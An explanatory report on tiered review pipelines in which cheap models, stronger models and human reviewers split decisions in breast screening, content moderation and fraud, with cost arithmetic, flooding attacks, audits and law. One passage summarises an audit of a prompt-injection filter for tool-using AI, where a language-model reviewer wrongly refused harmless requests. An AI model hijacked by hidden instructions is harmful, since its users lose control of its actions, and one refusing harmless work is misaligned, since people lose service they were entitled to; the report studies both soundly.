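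Tests on old images can also underestimate how many cases will go to arbitration. When Kelly and colleagues trialled an AI at 12 London sites, its recall rate rose to more than 11% at launch, which would have sent many more cases to arbitration than expected from the retrospective data.

A much larger randomised trial, EDITH, has begun in England and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes three groups. The first gets standard double reading. In the second, the AI checks for cancers that a human expert may have missed, and in the third, it checks the scans before the experts do. The trial should compare these two ways of using AI within one national programme, which the existing studies can't do. The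 Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomed the start of recruitment but warned that the trial won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

LIBRA, a registered study in Leeds, deals more directly with cancers that the AI flags but the panel dismisses. According to ISRCTN's *A prospective study to assess the impact and benefits*, it aims to measure how Mia's output influences arbitration. When a panel rejects an AI flag, researchers will also need to follow the woman for at least the three years until her next screening, to learn whether panels dismiss too many early cancers.

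## Sending disputes to a stronger model before a person

A screening programme sends its disagreements straight to a panel of specialists, so each one is expensive to resolve. A content platform can spend less by having cheap models judge every post, a stronger and slower model judge the posts they disagree on, and a person review only the posts the stronger model can't settle.

### What each tier adds to the cost

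With three tiers, the expected cost of a case is:

c₁ + d₁c₂ + d₁d₂r + L

Here c₁ is the cost of running the cheap models on one case, d₁ is the alarm rate, c₂ is the price of an answer from the stronger model, d₂ is the share of disputes the stronger model passes on, r is the price of a human review, and L is the expected cost of the remaining mistakes. Any further tier would add its price multiplied by the share of cases that reach it.

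The stronger model pays for itself if c₂ is less than (1 − d₂)(r + H − S). For the disputes that the stronger model settles, H is the average cost per dispute of the mistakes a reviewer would make, and S is the same average for the stronger model's mistakes.

Suppose the stronger model in the running example costs 2 cents per post and can clear disputed posts but not remove them. It clears 70% of the harmless posts and mistakenly clears 10% of the harmful ones. People review the rest and are right 95% of the time.

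| Per day | Disputes go straight to people | Stronger model clears some first |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | $0 | $119 |
| Human reviews | 5,942 ($5,942) | 1,891 ($1,891) |
| Harmful posts left up after a dispute | 9 ($900) | 26 ($2,610) |
| Harmless posts removed after a dispute | 288 ($1,440) | 86 ($432) |
| Silent errors | 99 ($1,445) | 99 ($1,445) |
| Total | $9,727 | $6,497 |

The daily cost falls by a third, and the platform needs 13 reviewers instead of 39. On these figures, the stronger model would be worth running at any price below 56 cents a post. Zellinger and Thomson's reasoning models cost at most 8 cents for a hard mathematics problem, so the price of computing is unlikely to be the deciding factor.

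The harmful posts that the model clears matter much more. If it cleared 29% of the harmful posts in this queue instead of 10%, the whole saving would disappear. Even a model that rarely misses harmful posts in ordinary traffic could do this, because every harmful post in the queue has already been missed by one of the cheap models, and models often make the same errors.

Each reviewer also sees more harmful posts, because about 8.6% of the posts in the remaining queue are harmful, up from 3.0%. A reviewer who opens 180 posts a day sees about 15 harmful ones instead of five or six.

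### Agreement-based cascading

Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, tested a design in which every tier consists of models. It works as follows:

1. A few small models, usually two or three, answer the question separately.
2. The system counts the share of them that gave the most common answer.
3. If that share is above a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise it puts the question to a tier of larger models, which vote in the same way.
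4. The top tier answers whatever is left, and its answer stands.

The operator sets each threshold using about 100 labelled examples, so that the chance of accepting a wrong answer stays below a small tolerance, ε. With two tiers, the cascade's error rate is then at most ε higher than the large model's.

The average cost of a two-tier cascade, as a fraction of the large model's cost, is k^(1 − ρ)γ + D. Here k is the number of small models, γ is the cost of one small model relative to the large one, and D is the share of questions passed to the large model. ρ ranges from 0, when the small models' costs add up in full, to 1, when running them in parallel makes the group cost the same as one small model. With three small models, ρ at 0 and 30% of questions passed to the large model, the cascade costs 36% as much as the large model if each small model costs 1/50 as much, 90% if each costs 1/5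 as much, and 180% if each costs half as much.

In one of the tests, the three models in the lowest tier together cost 58 cents per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), the three in the middle tier together cost $2.58, and the single model at the top cost $5. If all of them use the same number of tokens, the middle tier saves money only if it settles more than 52% of the questions that reach it.

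In that test, Kolawole and colleagues' cascade matched the accuracy of rival cascades at between a half and a twenty-fifth of their price. Compared with the best single model rather than other cascades, it cut the cost of renting processors by about two-thirds for image tasks, but by only 10% to 30% for text. When the small models ran on a user's own device, simulated communication delays fell by a factor of 5 to 14. The cascade was usually one or two percentage points more accurate than single models with the same computing budget.

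Models cost so much less than a human reviewer that putting a model tier before the reviewer can save money even if it settles few cases. But when harm is rare, the operator needs separate error tolerances for harmful and harmless posts. If only 1% of posts were harmful, clearing every post would meet an overall error tolerance of 1%.

### Cases that neither model gets right

*The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the online retailer Wayfair used two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to decide whether a product image met 11 rules for the main picture of a listing. One version answered directly and the other reasoned first. A small trained network, the router, predicted which version would be right about each image. It sent the image to a person if both seemed likely to fail or neither seemed reliable.

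The router sent 21.7% of the 1,405 test images to people because they looked difficult, and the two versions didn't necessarily disagree about them. On these images the direct version was right 39.7% of the time and the reasoning version 33.8%. Both were wrong on 50.8%, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have been wrong on about half. Extra reasoning, if anything, made the answers worse on the images where a tiered design would be most likely to use it.

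Both versions failed together only on subjective rules. They both misjudged whether the product was the main focus on 17.4% of images, but never both failed any of the six objective rules, such as whether the picture contained text. A clearer rule might therefore reduce the queue more cheaply than a stronger model. Human review raised accuracy to 82.8%, from 69.3% for the reasoning version alone. However, Lyu and colleagues counted every human decision as correct, and reviewers may also disagree on subjective rules. About 22% of the automatic decisions were still wrong.

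Flash Lite is a cheap model from 2025, even when it reasons for longer, and a leading current model would probably settle more of these images. The test is therefore more a reason to check that a second tier is good enough than a reason not to have one.

### A shorter queue with more wrongful refusals

A model reviewer can also shorten a queue by blocking cases that a person would have allowed. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own filter for text sent to AI systems that use outside tools. To detect hidden instructions meant to hijack the system, the filter compares each text with fixed rules and known examples. It then allows the text, blocks it or refers it to a person.

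The filter alone referred 68.5% of 5,000 test requests to a person. The audit then added a small language model, Llama 3, which reviewed 1,628 of the referred requests at about 2.5 seconds each and refused 1,492 of them. This reduced the share of requests referred to a person to 38.6%, but the share of harmless requests refused without human review rose from 1.51% to 4.73% (from 23 to 72 out of 1,521).

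The model's 1,492 refusals included 49 harmless requests, so it saved about 30 human reviews for each wrongful refusal. But 70% of the test requests were malicious. If only 1% were, as in the running example, and the model refused harmless and malicious requests at the same rates as in the test, it would make about 3,600 extra refusals per 100,000 requests, and almost nine in ten would be wrong. At $1 a review and $5 a wrongful refusal, the platform would save $3,600 on reviews and lose about $16,000 on wrongful refusals.

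The filter's policy allowed the model to make a decision stricter but not to clear a request. The model judged 90 referred requests harmless, and all of them stayed in the queue. Clearing them would have released 57 harmless requests and 33 malicious ones, so the restriction did some good in this test. When nearly every case in the queue is harmless, however, a model can remove most of the queue if it is allowed to clear cases, but very little if it can only refuse them. The model also gave different verdicts on identical texts in 23 of the 360 groups it reviewed.

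### Meta moves reviews from people to language models

Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it was using language models to remove some posts from human review queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. This freed reviewers to work on posts more likely to be harmful. The company also said that the models were starting to outperform people in some policy areas.

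Meta was trying to reduce wrongful removals at the time. It estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then switched off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its mistakes in the United States.

The company later published two measures of its mistakes that are easy to confuse. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* says that just over 90% of removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct in the third quarter of 2025. Both can be true, as in the running example, where the two models wrongly remove 89 posts out of 100,000, which is 0.09% of all posts but 10% of automatic removals.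 On Meta's scale, the second measure meant about 53 million wrongful removals in the quarter, or more than half a million a day.

According to the same summary, weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% since January 2025. The share of removals that were wrong fell from at most two in ten to about one in ten. If these figures are comparable, the number of removals must have fallen by roughly four fifths, and most of the drop in mistakes came from making fewer removals rather than from better judgment.

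In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and use more advanced AI across its apps. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that supply moderators. The company gave several early results:

- The new systems found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught.
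- They caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.

Meta selected these results from its own tests. They cover scams and solicitation, where evidence such as a suspicious web address can help settle a case, and they provide little evidence of how well the systems judge satire or political insults. Meta says it will put AI first only where it has consistently outperformed the existing methods, and that it compares the systems' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers.

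Meta seems to have made the change quickly. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that language models had taken over half of all human review requests and would handle nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the takeover of that half to 2025. 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026, which fits better with Meta's statement in March that it was beginning to deploy the new systems.

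Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations. The Financial Times' sources expect the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta says the reason is quality, not cost. In the running example, the saving would be much larger than the gain in quality. If reviewers get 5% of disputed posts wrong, 13% fewer errors would lower that to about 4.4%. The improvement would be worth 5 cents a post, while avoiding the review would save $1. Meta's figures are averages, so they don't show how the models perform on the disputes that most need a person.

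Some Meta employees object that the models still block or hide harmless posts, that the rollout is too fast for the level of oversight, and that the company doesn't measure performance adequately. Meta rejects this criticism. The objections come from unnamed insiders and include no error rates, so they can't refute the 13% figure. But Meta's own reports show that a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled wrongful removals, which is a reason for caution about speed. The more decisions a platform automates, the more posts one such fault can affect before anyone notices.

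Meta also trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If people decide fewer cases, later models will have fewer new examples to learn from.

### Staffing at other platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content in each EU language and how accurate their automated tools are. In its first report, in autumn 2023, TikTok counted 6,125 moderators for the EU. X counted 2,294, though it had only somewhat fewer users there. X's next report, in March 2024, showed almost 20% fewer moderators, covering seven EU languages instead of 11. The European Commission then demanded more information about the cuts.

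Platforms don't all count moderators in the same way, and these figures predate the replacement of reviewers at Meta. They also don't show how many disputed posts reach a person. They still show that two platforms under the same law could staff moderation very differently. The law sets no number of moderators per user, but a large cut in staff can attract a regulator's attention.

### What the law requires of human review

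European law rarely requires a person to review a case just because two models disagree. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. Content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Software that reads mammograms generally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. Lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

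Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

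A token human check doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in closing drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. A bank whose analysts approve whatever the stronger model recommends could face the same objection.

The most direct duty on platforms is in Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, after a platform removes or restricts a post or suspends an account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and platforms can't fully automate them. Small companies are exempt. Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against account closures, but the EU duty also covers ordinary posts.

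A model may still draft the decision on a complaint, so the minimum number of staff depends on how long a genuine human check takes. In the running example, suppose that half of the users whose posts the platform wrongly removed complain, along with a tenth of those whose posts it rightly removed, and that a person spends ten minutes on each complaint. The automatic removals then lead to about 126 complaints a day, and handling them takes about four people at the same 85% workload as before.

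If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the platform wrongly removes 1,530 posts a day automatically. Complaints rise to about 850 a day and take 28 people to handle. The team that reviews disagreements can shrink from 39 to 20, but the total staff rises from 43 to 48. A stronger model that sees only the disputes would not reduce these complaints, because the cheap models agreed on all of those removals.

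## Users who probe the system or flood the queue

The calculations so far assume that users don't react to the system, but spammers, fraudsters and organised harassers do. They can flood the queue, look for cases that get past every model, work out the system's thresholds from its responses, and profit from the harm a case does while it waits for a reviewer.

### What a flood costs each side

The platform's 39 reviewers can handle 7,020 posts a day and normally receive 5,942. About 1,080 extra disputed posts a day, roughly 1% of traffic, would use up the remaining capacity. *RADAMS* (2021) uses the term "informational denial-of-service" for attacks that overload people's attention.

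Suppose someone sends harmless posts that the two models always disagree on, at a cost of one cent each. The reviewers can't tell these from ordinary disputed posts, so they open 7,020 posts at random and leave the rest up.

| Extra disputed posts a day | Sender's cost | Ordinary alarms left unreviewed | Harmful posts among them | Platform's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 | 0 | 0 | Longer waits only |
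| 2,000 | $20 | 690 | 21 | $1,800 |
| 5,000 | $50 | 2,130 | 65 | $5,600 |
| 10,000 | $100 | 3,325 | 101 | $8,800 |

Once reviewers have no spare capacity, the platform loses about a dollar for every cent the sender spends. Handling 2,000 extra posts at the usual 85% load would take 13 more reviewers and cost $2,340 a day, more than the platform loses by leaving some alarms unreviewed.

A flood also makes each review less valuable. With about 7,800 extra posts a day, only 1.3% of disputed posts are harmful, and the average review is no longer worth $1. For $78, the sender eliminates the $9,700 a day that the platform saved by reviewing disagreements.

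The price of one cent applies only if the sender knows what makes the models disagree. Only 5.8% of ordinary harmless posts cause a disagreement, so a sender without that knowledge would need about 34,000 posts to raise 2,000 alarms. That would increase traffic by a third, which the platform would probably notice. Keeping users from learning what the models disagree on therefore protects the queue as well as the thresholds.

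### Bug reports that cost almost nothing to write

The best-documented overload of a human queue involves bug bounties, programmes that pay people to report security flaws in software. Someone has to check every report. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the company as saying that automated submissions had surged and that the vast majority of them were invalid. Google had complained of AI-generated reports of nonexistent bugs as early as March, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026).

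The history of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows why a low success rate doesn't discourage senders. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes it in *The pressure* and earlier posts on the same blog. From 2019 curl paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, or about $1,150 each. The share of reports that were real fell from more than 15% to below 5% in 2025. At 5%, a report still earned its sender about $57 on average, far more than it costs to have a language model write one.

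Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026. Reports declined at first, according to his February 2026 newsletter, but by May they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, puts the share of reports that were confirmed back at 15% to 16%. Reviewers then had to read six or seven reports to find a flaw, down from more than 20, but they had more work in total.

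Removing the reward may have reduced the junk, but in the same months curl also changed its reporting platform twice and AI tools improved. Bounties also can't fully explain the earlier surge, since other open-source projects that paid them, such as Ruby and Node, saw no comparable rise. The case is good evidence that submissions that take little effort can overwhelm reviewers whose time is expensive, but it isn't evidence of deliberate attacks, since most of these senders presumably wanted a reward or hoped to help.

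### How long a hidden rule stays hidden

Every response a user can see carries some information about the rule, and a delay can too. If the platform holds disputed posts for review, a user who has to wait can infer that the models disagreed. Releasing those posts while they await review hides the disagreement.

Strategic classification is the study of how people change the way they present themselves to get a better result from a classifier. In the standard model, the operator publishes a rule, and each person games it if the benefit outweighs the effort or expense of changing. Keeping the rule secret may help only briefly. Geary and Gouk (2025) tested this in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, using simulated users who shared their results, 5% of which were false. On credit card data, a hidden but fixed rule did well at first, but within 100 shared results its accuracy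 had fallen to what it would have been if the rule were public.

Keeping the rule secret can also hurt honest people, who have to guess what it requires. Geary and Gouk cite work by Ghalme and colleagues showing that secrecy can considerably reduce the operator's accuracy.

### What a coin toss adds

Geary and Gouk instead recommend announcing two rules and choosing between them at random for each case. Suppose a sender gains $10 if a post passes. Disguising it from either of two models costs $6, and disguising it from both costs $12. Against one known model, the sender spends $6 to gain $10. If the platform tosses a coin between the models, fooling one gains only $5 on average for $6, and fooling both gains $10 for $12, so the sender gives up. Announcing the coin toss doesn't weaken the defense, because nobody can learn the result in advance.

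In tests on three datasets, choosing at random between two decision trees raised accuracy after gaming by 8 to 15 percentage points over the best single tree, measured at the level of gaming difficulty where randomizing helped most. Randomizing made no difference when gaming was so easy that everyone did it or so hard that nobody did. Adding more than two trees helped little. The users were simulated and perfectly rational, and real users would probably respond less predictably.

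The platform in the running example already runs both of its models on every post, so the sender has to pay $12 to fool both or risk a human review. It therefore shouldn't switch to picking one of them at random. It could instead draw two models at random from a larger pool, which would help if the models have different weaknesses but add little if they are similar.

A random rule can also make small changes unprofitable. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) proves that an operator can set the chances of acceptance so that nobody gains by manipulating their features. In the example, if lowering a post's risk score by one point costs the sender $1, each one-point drop should raise the post's chance of passing by at most ten percentage points. But identical posts from honest users near the boundary will sometimes get different results. Geary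 and Gouk reply that a strict fixed rule is unfair too, because it rejects honest people who can't or won't game it.

### Random inspection as a deterrent

Randomness can also determine which cases a human reviews. In an inspection game, an inspector chooses whether to check and another person chooses whether to cheat. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, nobody cheats and the checks are wasted, but if the inspector stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Both sides therefore end up acting at random, and some cheating continues.

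An inspector does better by publicly committing to a rate of random checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that the rate can stay the same as before, but the person being inspected now complies. The commitment has to be credible, for example through a random draw that outsiders can verify.

If a review always detects cheating, the share of posts that must be reviewed at random to deter it is the gain from cheating divided by the penalty. Suppose a harmful post that passes both models is worth $10 to its sender, and the penalty is losing an account. If the account is worth $1,000, the platform has to review 1% of the posts that both models clear, or about 930 a day. If the account is worth $50, the platform has to review 20%, which is more than two and a half times what the whole team can do. If a new account costs less than $10, even reviewing every post will not deter the sender.

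Two field trials support the case for unpredictability. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) used undercover shoppers to see which stalls in Chile broke a September ban on selling hake. Inspections on an unpredictable schedule reduced illegal sales by 19 percentage points, while the 6-point reduction from predictable inspections was not distinguishable from zero. In India, J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* reports that police checkpoints at randomly chosen locations cut night-time accidents by 29% and deaths by 30%, while fixed checkpoints at the most promising location had no effect. The trial's registry entry, by Banerjee et al. (2017), gives smaller reductions of 17% and 25%.

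Inspections can also teach people how to pass them. Chilean inspectors were lenient about frozen hake, which vendors could claim to have bought before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas either hid it or presented it as frozen. Twice-weekly inspections seemed to work less well than weekly ones, though the difference could be due to chance. In India, more frequent surprise checks worked better. A platform should expect similar behaviour around any exemption its reviewers allow, such as one for satire.

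People can plan around a fixed order of review, just as they can around a fixed checkpoint. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) treats the choice of which alerts to investigate as a game because violators adapt to it. If reviewers always start with one category of post, a flood in that category can leave the others unreviewed. Reserving some reviews for a random draw across all categories avoids this, but means reviewers open some less suspicious posts.

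### Cases that every model clears

The platform can see a flood, but it gets no alarm when a sender finds wording that both models clear, however often the sender reuses it. Twenty such posts a day would do $2,000 of harm, slightly more than the platform loses to a flood of 2,000 disputed posts. The error correlation measured on ordinary traffic doesn't limit this harm, because the sender deliberately chooses posts that both models get wrong.

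In authorised push payment fraud, for example, criminals persuade victims to transfer the money themselves. The customer, device and password can all be genuine, so two models designed to detect impostors will probably agree that nothing is wrong. Payment Expert (2026) reports that British losses to this kind of fraud rose 19% to £576.4 million in 2025, while unauthorised losses, mainly card fraud, fell 5% to £703.4 million. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports the same pattern for the first half of 2026, with authorised losses up 22% and unauthorised losses down 2%.

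The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank similarly found that, across Europe, stronger checks on customers' identity still work against the frauds they were designed to stop, but manipulation of the people making payments is increasing (EBA, 2025). These totals fit the idea that fraudsters move to whatever the controls don't cover. They can't show that the same criminals switched methods, and better AI tools for writing scams might have increased authorised fraud anyway.

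It is harder to say whether Britain's reimbursement rule moved fraud to payments it doesn't cover. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud on domestic payments. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* says that victims got back 88% of eligible losses in the first year but that refunds are not stopping the fraud. UK Finance represents the banks that pay these refunds, and it wants technology companies to take on more responsibility. The consumer group Which? points to a sharp increase in fraud on international transfers and transfers within the same bank, which the rule doesn't cover. But Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* had described a jump in international losses a year earlier, so the rule may not be the main cause. Banks pay the refunds, so the rule changes criminals' behaviour only if it leads banks to block more payments.

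### Profiting from the wait

If the platform leaves disputed posts up and reviews them in order of arrival, a flood of 2,000 posts a day adds about 920 to the backlog every day. After eight days, a new post waits more than 24 hours for review. If harmful posts do all their harm in the first day, review then comes too late to prevent any of it. The 180 harmful posts that the models disagree on each day then cost $18,000 a day instead of $900. By then, the sender has spent $160. Reviewing the newest posts first would avoid most of this loss.

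Holding disputed posts instead gives an advantage to people who want to silence someone. If the platform treats a user's report as a judgment that can conflict with the models', a group can create a dispute over any post it dislikes by reporting it. Sugebo (2026), in *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, alleges that coordinated reporting led TikTok to remove large amounts of material by Ethiopian creators, including one with 5.4 million followers. The allegation comes from one outlet, and an outsider can't easily tell coordinated reports from many separate complaints. But for *The Insta-mafia*, AlgorithmWatch also monitored two criminal groups that reported Facebook and Instagram users for profit.

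A platform can reduce the problem by giving less weight to reports from new accounts, or from accounts whose earlier reports proved wrong, and by counting a burst of reports from linked accounts as one report. But a newcomer who reports a real threat then gets a slower response.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

Grouping similar posts is probably the best first response to a flood. If 2,000 posts fall into groups of 50, reviewers can settle them with 40 decisions. But each mistake then affects 50 posts, and honest users who share the same slogan or news story may be grouped with the spam. Reviewers could check two posts from each group and split the group if the decisions differ, which would take 80 reviews and catch many of these mistakes. Grouping helps less when a sender's posts all look different, and language models make such posts easier to produce.

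Rate limits work best when they apply only to disputed posts. Suppose the platform allows each account five disputed posts a day and holds any more until the next day. A typical user who writes 20 harmless posts a day would exceed the limit less than once in three years. At the same volume, a user whose dialect or subject splits the models 30% of the time would exceed it on 58% of days. The limit would therefore mostly affect people whose posts the models already judge badly. The sender of 2,000 disputed posts would need 400 accounts to submit them all in one day, which is a serious obstacle only if accounts are expensive.

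Accounts are often easy to replace. Cluley (2026) reports that X told British MPs it suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam. At curl, people whom Stenberg banned could return the next day under a new name, according to LWN. Identity checks would make bans and random inspections more effective by making accounts harder to replace, but they would also exclude people without documents and endanger some who have good reason to stay anonymous. Checking only accounts that raise many alarms would be milder, but it would still affect users whom the models wrongly flag. Automatic enforcement also makes errors. In March 2026, a faulty spam filter at X wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

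A deposit that the sender loses if a submission is worthless would suit bug reports. Stenberg decided not to charge an entry fee because international payments are complicated and a fee would exclude some people with genuine findings. A deposit wouldn't stop the flood in the running example, because those posts are harmless and the sender would get the money back. Large platforms in the EU can't charge for complaints about moderation, but after a warning they can stop processing complaints from people who repeatedly submit clearly unfounded ones. X's *Misuse of Reporting Features Policy* has similar steps, beginning with a challenge the user must complete before sending another report.

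Delayed or less detailed feedback slows probing, but not by much if users share results. If each answer takes a day, 100 accounts can still collect 100 answers in one day. Honest users lose more, because they can't correct a mistake or appeal effectively without knowing what they did wrong. EU law also requires platforms to give specific reasons for most removals. Withholding the models' scores is easier to justify, since a user can understand a decision without them.

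Random review helps find wording that passes every model. If a sender posts the same harmful text 500 times a day, reviewers who check 1% of the posts that both models clear will almost certainly find a copy within a day, and grouping can then remove the rest. If the sender posts only 20 copies a day, finding one takes about six days on average. These reviews would use most of the team's spare capacity, so the platform would need about six more reviewers, at roughly $1,080 a day, to avoid becoming more vulnerable to floods. At the usual 5% error rate, reviewers would also wrongly remove about 47 harmless posts a day. Requiring a second reviewer to confirm each removal would reduce that to two or three if the reviewers' errors are independent.

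Reserve staff don't burden honest users, but paying them to wait is expensive. Six extra reviewers would cost $1,080 a day. They would cover a flood of 2,000 posts and prevent about $1,800 of losses on each day it happened, so they are worth keeping for this purpose only if such floods occur on at least about 60% of days. Calling in trained reviewers from other work makes more sense. At one and a half times the usual price, the 922 additional reviews would cost about $1,380, which the platform would pay only on days when it needed them.

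## Auditing unreviewed cases and resetting thresholds

Randomly checking posts that both models clear is the most direct way to measure how often they miss the same harmful post, and it can also catch a sender's repeated text. Without these checks, the platform learns the correct label only for posts that someone opens, and these selective labels distort its performance figures and retraining data.

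### What reviewed cases leave out

The distortion can be large. In the British data that Kelly and colleagues analysed, Google's AI flagged 91% of the cancers that the original screening had found. When they also counted cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, the figure was 54%. A hospital that knew only about the cancers its own readers had found would have measured 91%.

A model trained only on reviewed cases can learn a pattern that is backwards for unreviewed ones. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using only patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. Among tested patients, the models predicted who would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, they predicted serious heart problems within 30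 days with an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.48, which is worse than chance. The two outcomes differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a simulation produced a similar failure. Doctors test a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, so a normal ECG can look like a warning sign among tested patients.

Moderation models could learn the same kind of error if bland posts reach reviewers only after many user reports. Retraining only on reviewers' decisions also leaves out every silent error. If the platform instead treated every answer the models agree on as correct, it would train them on their own mistakes.

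The usual daily figures don't reveal the problem. A rise in error correlation shortens the queue without changing its precision, so it looks like an improvement. The override rate, the share of reviews in which a person rejects a model's answer, doesn't help either. On every disputed post, exactly one model is wrong, so accurate reviewers always reject half of the two models' answers, and the models' average accuracy on reviewed posts is always 50%, however good or bad the models are. If users find new wording that gets 50 harmful posts a day past both models, none of these figures changes.

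The number of automatic removals does rise, from 899 to 2,385 a day, when the correlation between the two models' errors goes from 0 to 0.5. A rise like this could also mean that harmful posts have become more common, but a small audit would distinguish the two explanations. Among 100 randomly chosen removals, about 10 would be mistakes if errors were independent and about 64 if the correlation were 0.5. Harmful posts that stay up are much harder to measure because they are rare among posts that both models clear.

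### How many posts to audit

If a share p of cases are errors, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a rule of thumb called the rule of three. If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. An audit of 3,000 cases with no errors therefore suggests a rate below 0.1%. A formula that Deng (2026) applies to fraud teams in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* gives the exact minimum for that limit, which is 2,995 cases.

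A limit of 0.1% would allow 93 missed harmful posts a day, since the two models clear about 93,000. That is almost as many as the 100 that one model would miss on its own. If the models' errors are independent, an audit of 3,000 cleared posts would find 0.3 harmful ones on average, and none 72% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would find 1.7 on average, and none 17% of the time. If the platform treated two or more harmful posts as a warning, it would notice the higher correlation only about half the time.

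If the platform audited 12,000 posts with a warning threshold of four, it would notice a problem 92% of the time and raise a false warning 4% of the time. At $1 a review, the audit would cost $12,000, or $400 a day spread over a month.

These figures are for auditors who make no mistakes. At the usual 5% error rate, auditors would report about 150 false findings along with the one or two real cases, so two further reviewers would have to confirm each finding. That adds only about 160 reviews if the reviewers' errors are independent.

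Stratified sampling can find more missed harmful posts with the same number of reviews by auditing some groups at a higher rate. Suppose the 10% of cleared posts with the highest risk scores contain 80% of the missed harmful posts. If 2,400 of the 3,000 audits go to that group, they should find about two harmful posts if errors are independent and 11 if the correlation is 0.5. To estimate the total number missed, the platform counts each harmful post found in the high-risk group as about four and each one found elsewhere as about 140.

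The disadvantage is that only 600 audits cover the other nine tenths. Even if those audits turn up no harmful posts, that group could still contain more than 400 a day. It would include coded language that both models score as clearly harmless, so a platform worried about deliberate evasion should keep a larger share of the audit purely random.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) combines model-guided sampling with labels from a language model to produce daily prevalence estimates. This makes large samples affordable, but the language model may miss the same posts as the models it is checking. People still need to label some of the sample, including posts that the language model labels as harmless.

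Audits also take up staff time that could go to ordinary reviews. In Deng's simulation on past online payments, a payment could skip review only if audits had shown that similar payments were safe enough. With 5% of payments audited, people reviewed 27.0% in total, because many payments lacked that evidence. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%. The best audit rate was higher in two other datasets, so an operator would have to find the best rate for its own data.

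### Outcomes that arrive later

Some errors eventually surface without an audit. A cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it (a chargeback), a user appeals against a removal, or a woman develops symptoms between screenings. These outcomes cost little to collect because customers, users and doctors do most of the work, but they take time. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured a system in which only 30% of compromised cards were blocked within a day of the first fraud, and most within a week to ten days. The wait is up to three years for cancers found between screenings or at the next one.

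Late outcomes are selective too. Appeals reveal wrongful removals but not harmful posts that stay up, and only some users complain. Chargebacks reveal fraud among approved payments, but a blocked payment never produces one, so the bank can't tell how many honest customers it turned away. *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* (Manapat) describes how the payments company Stripe addresses this by adding some randomness to live decisions. For example, a bank could let through a small random share of the payments it would normally block and see which turn out to be fraudulent. A content platform could hardly justify doing the same with threats of violence.

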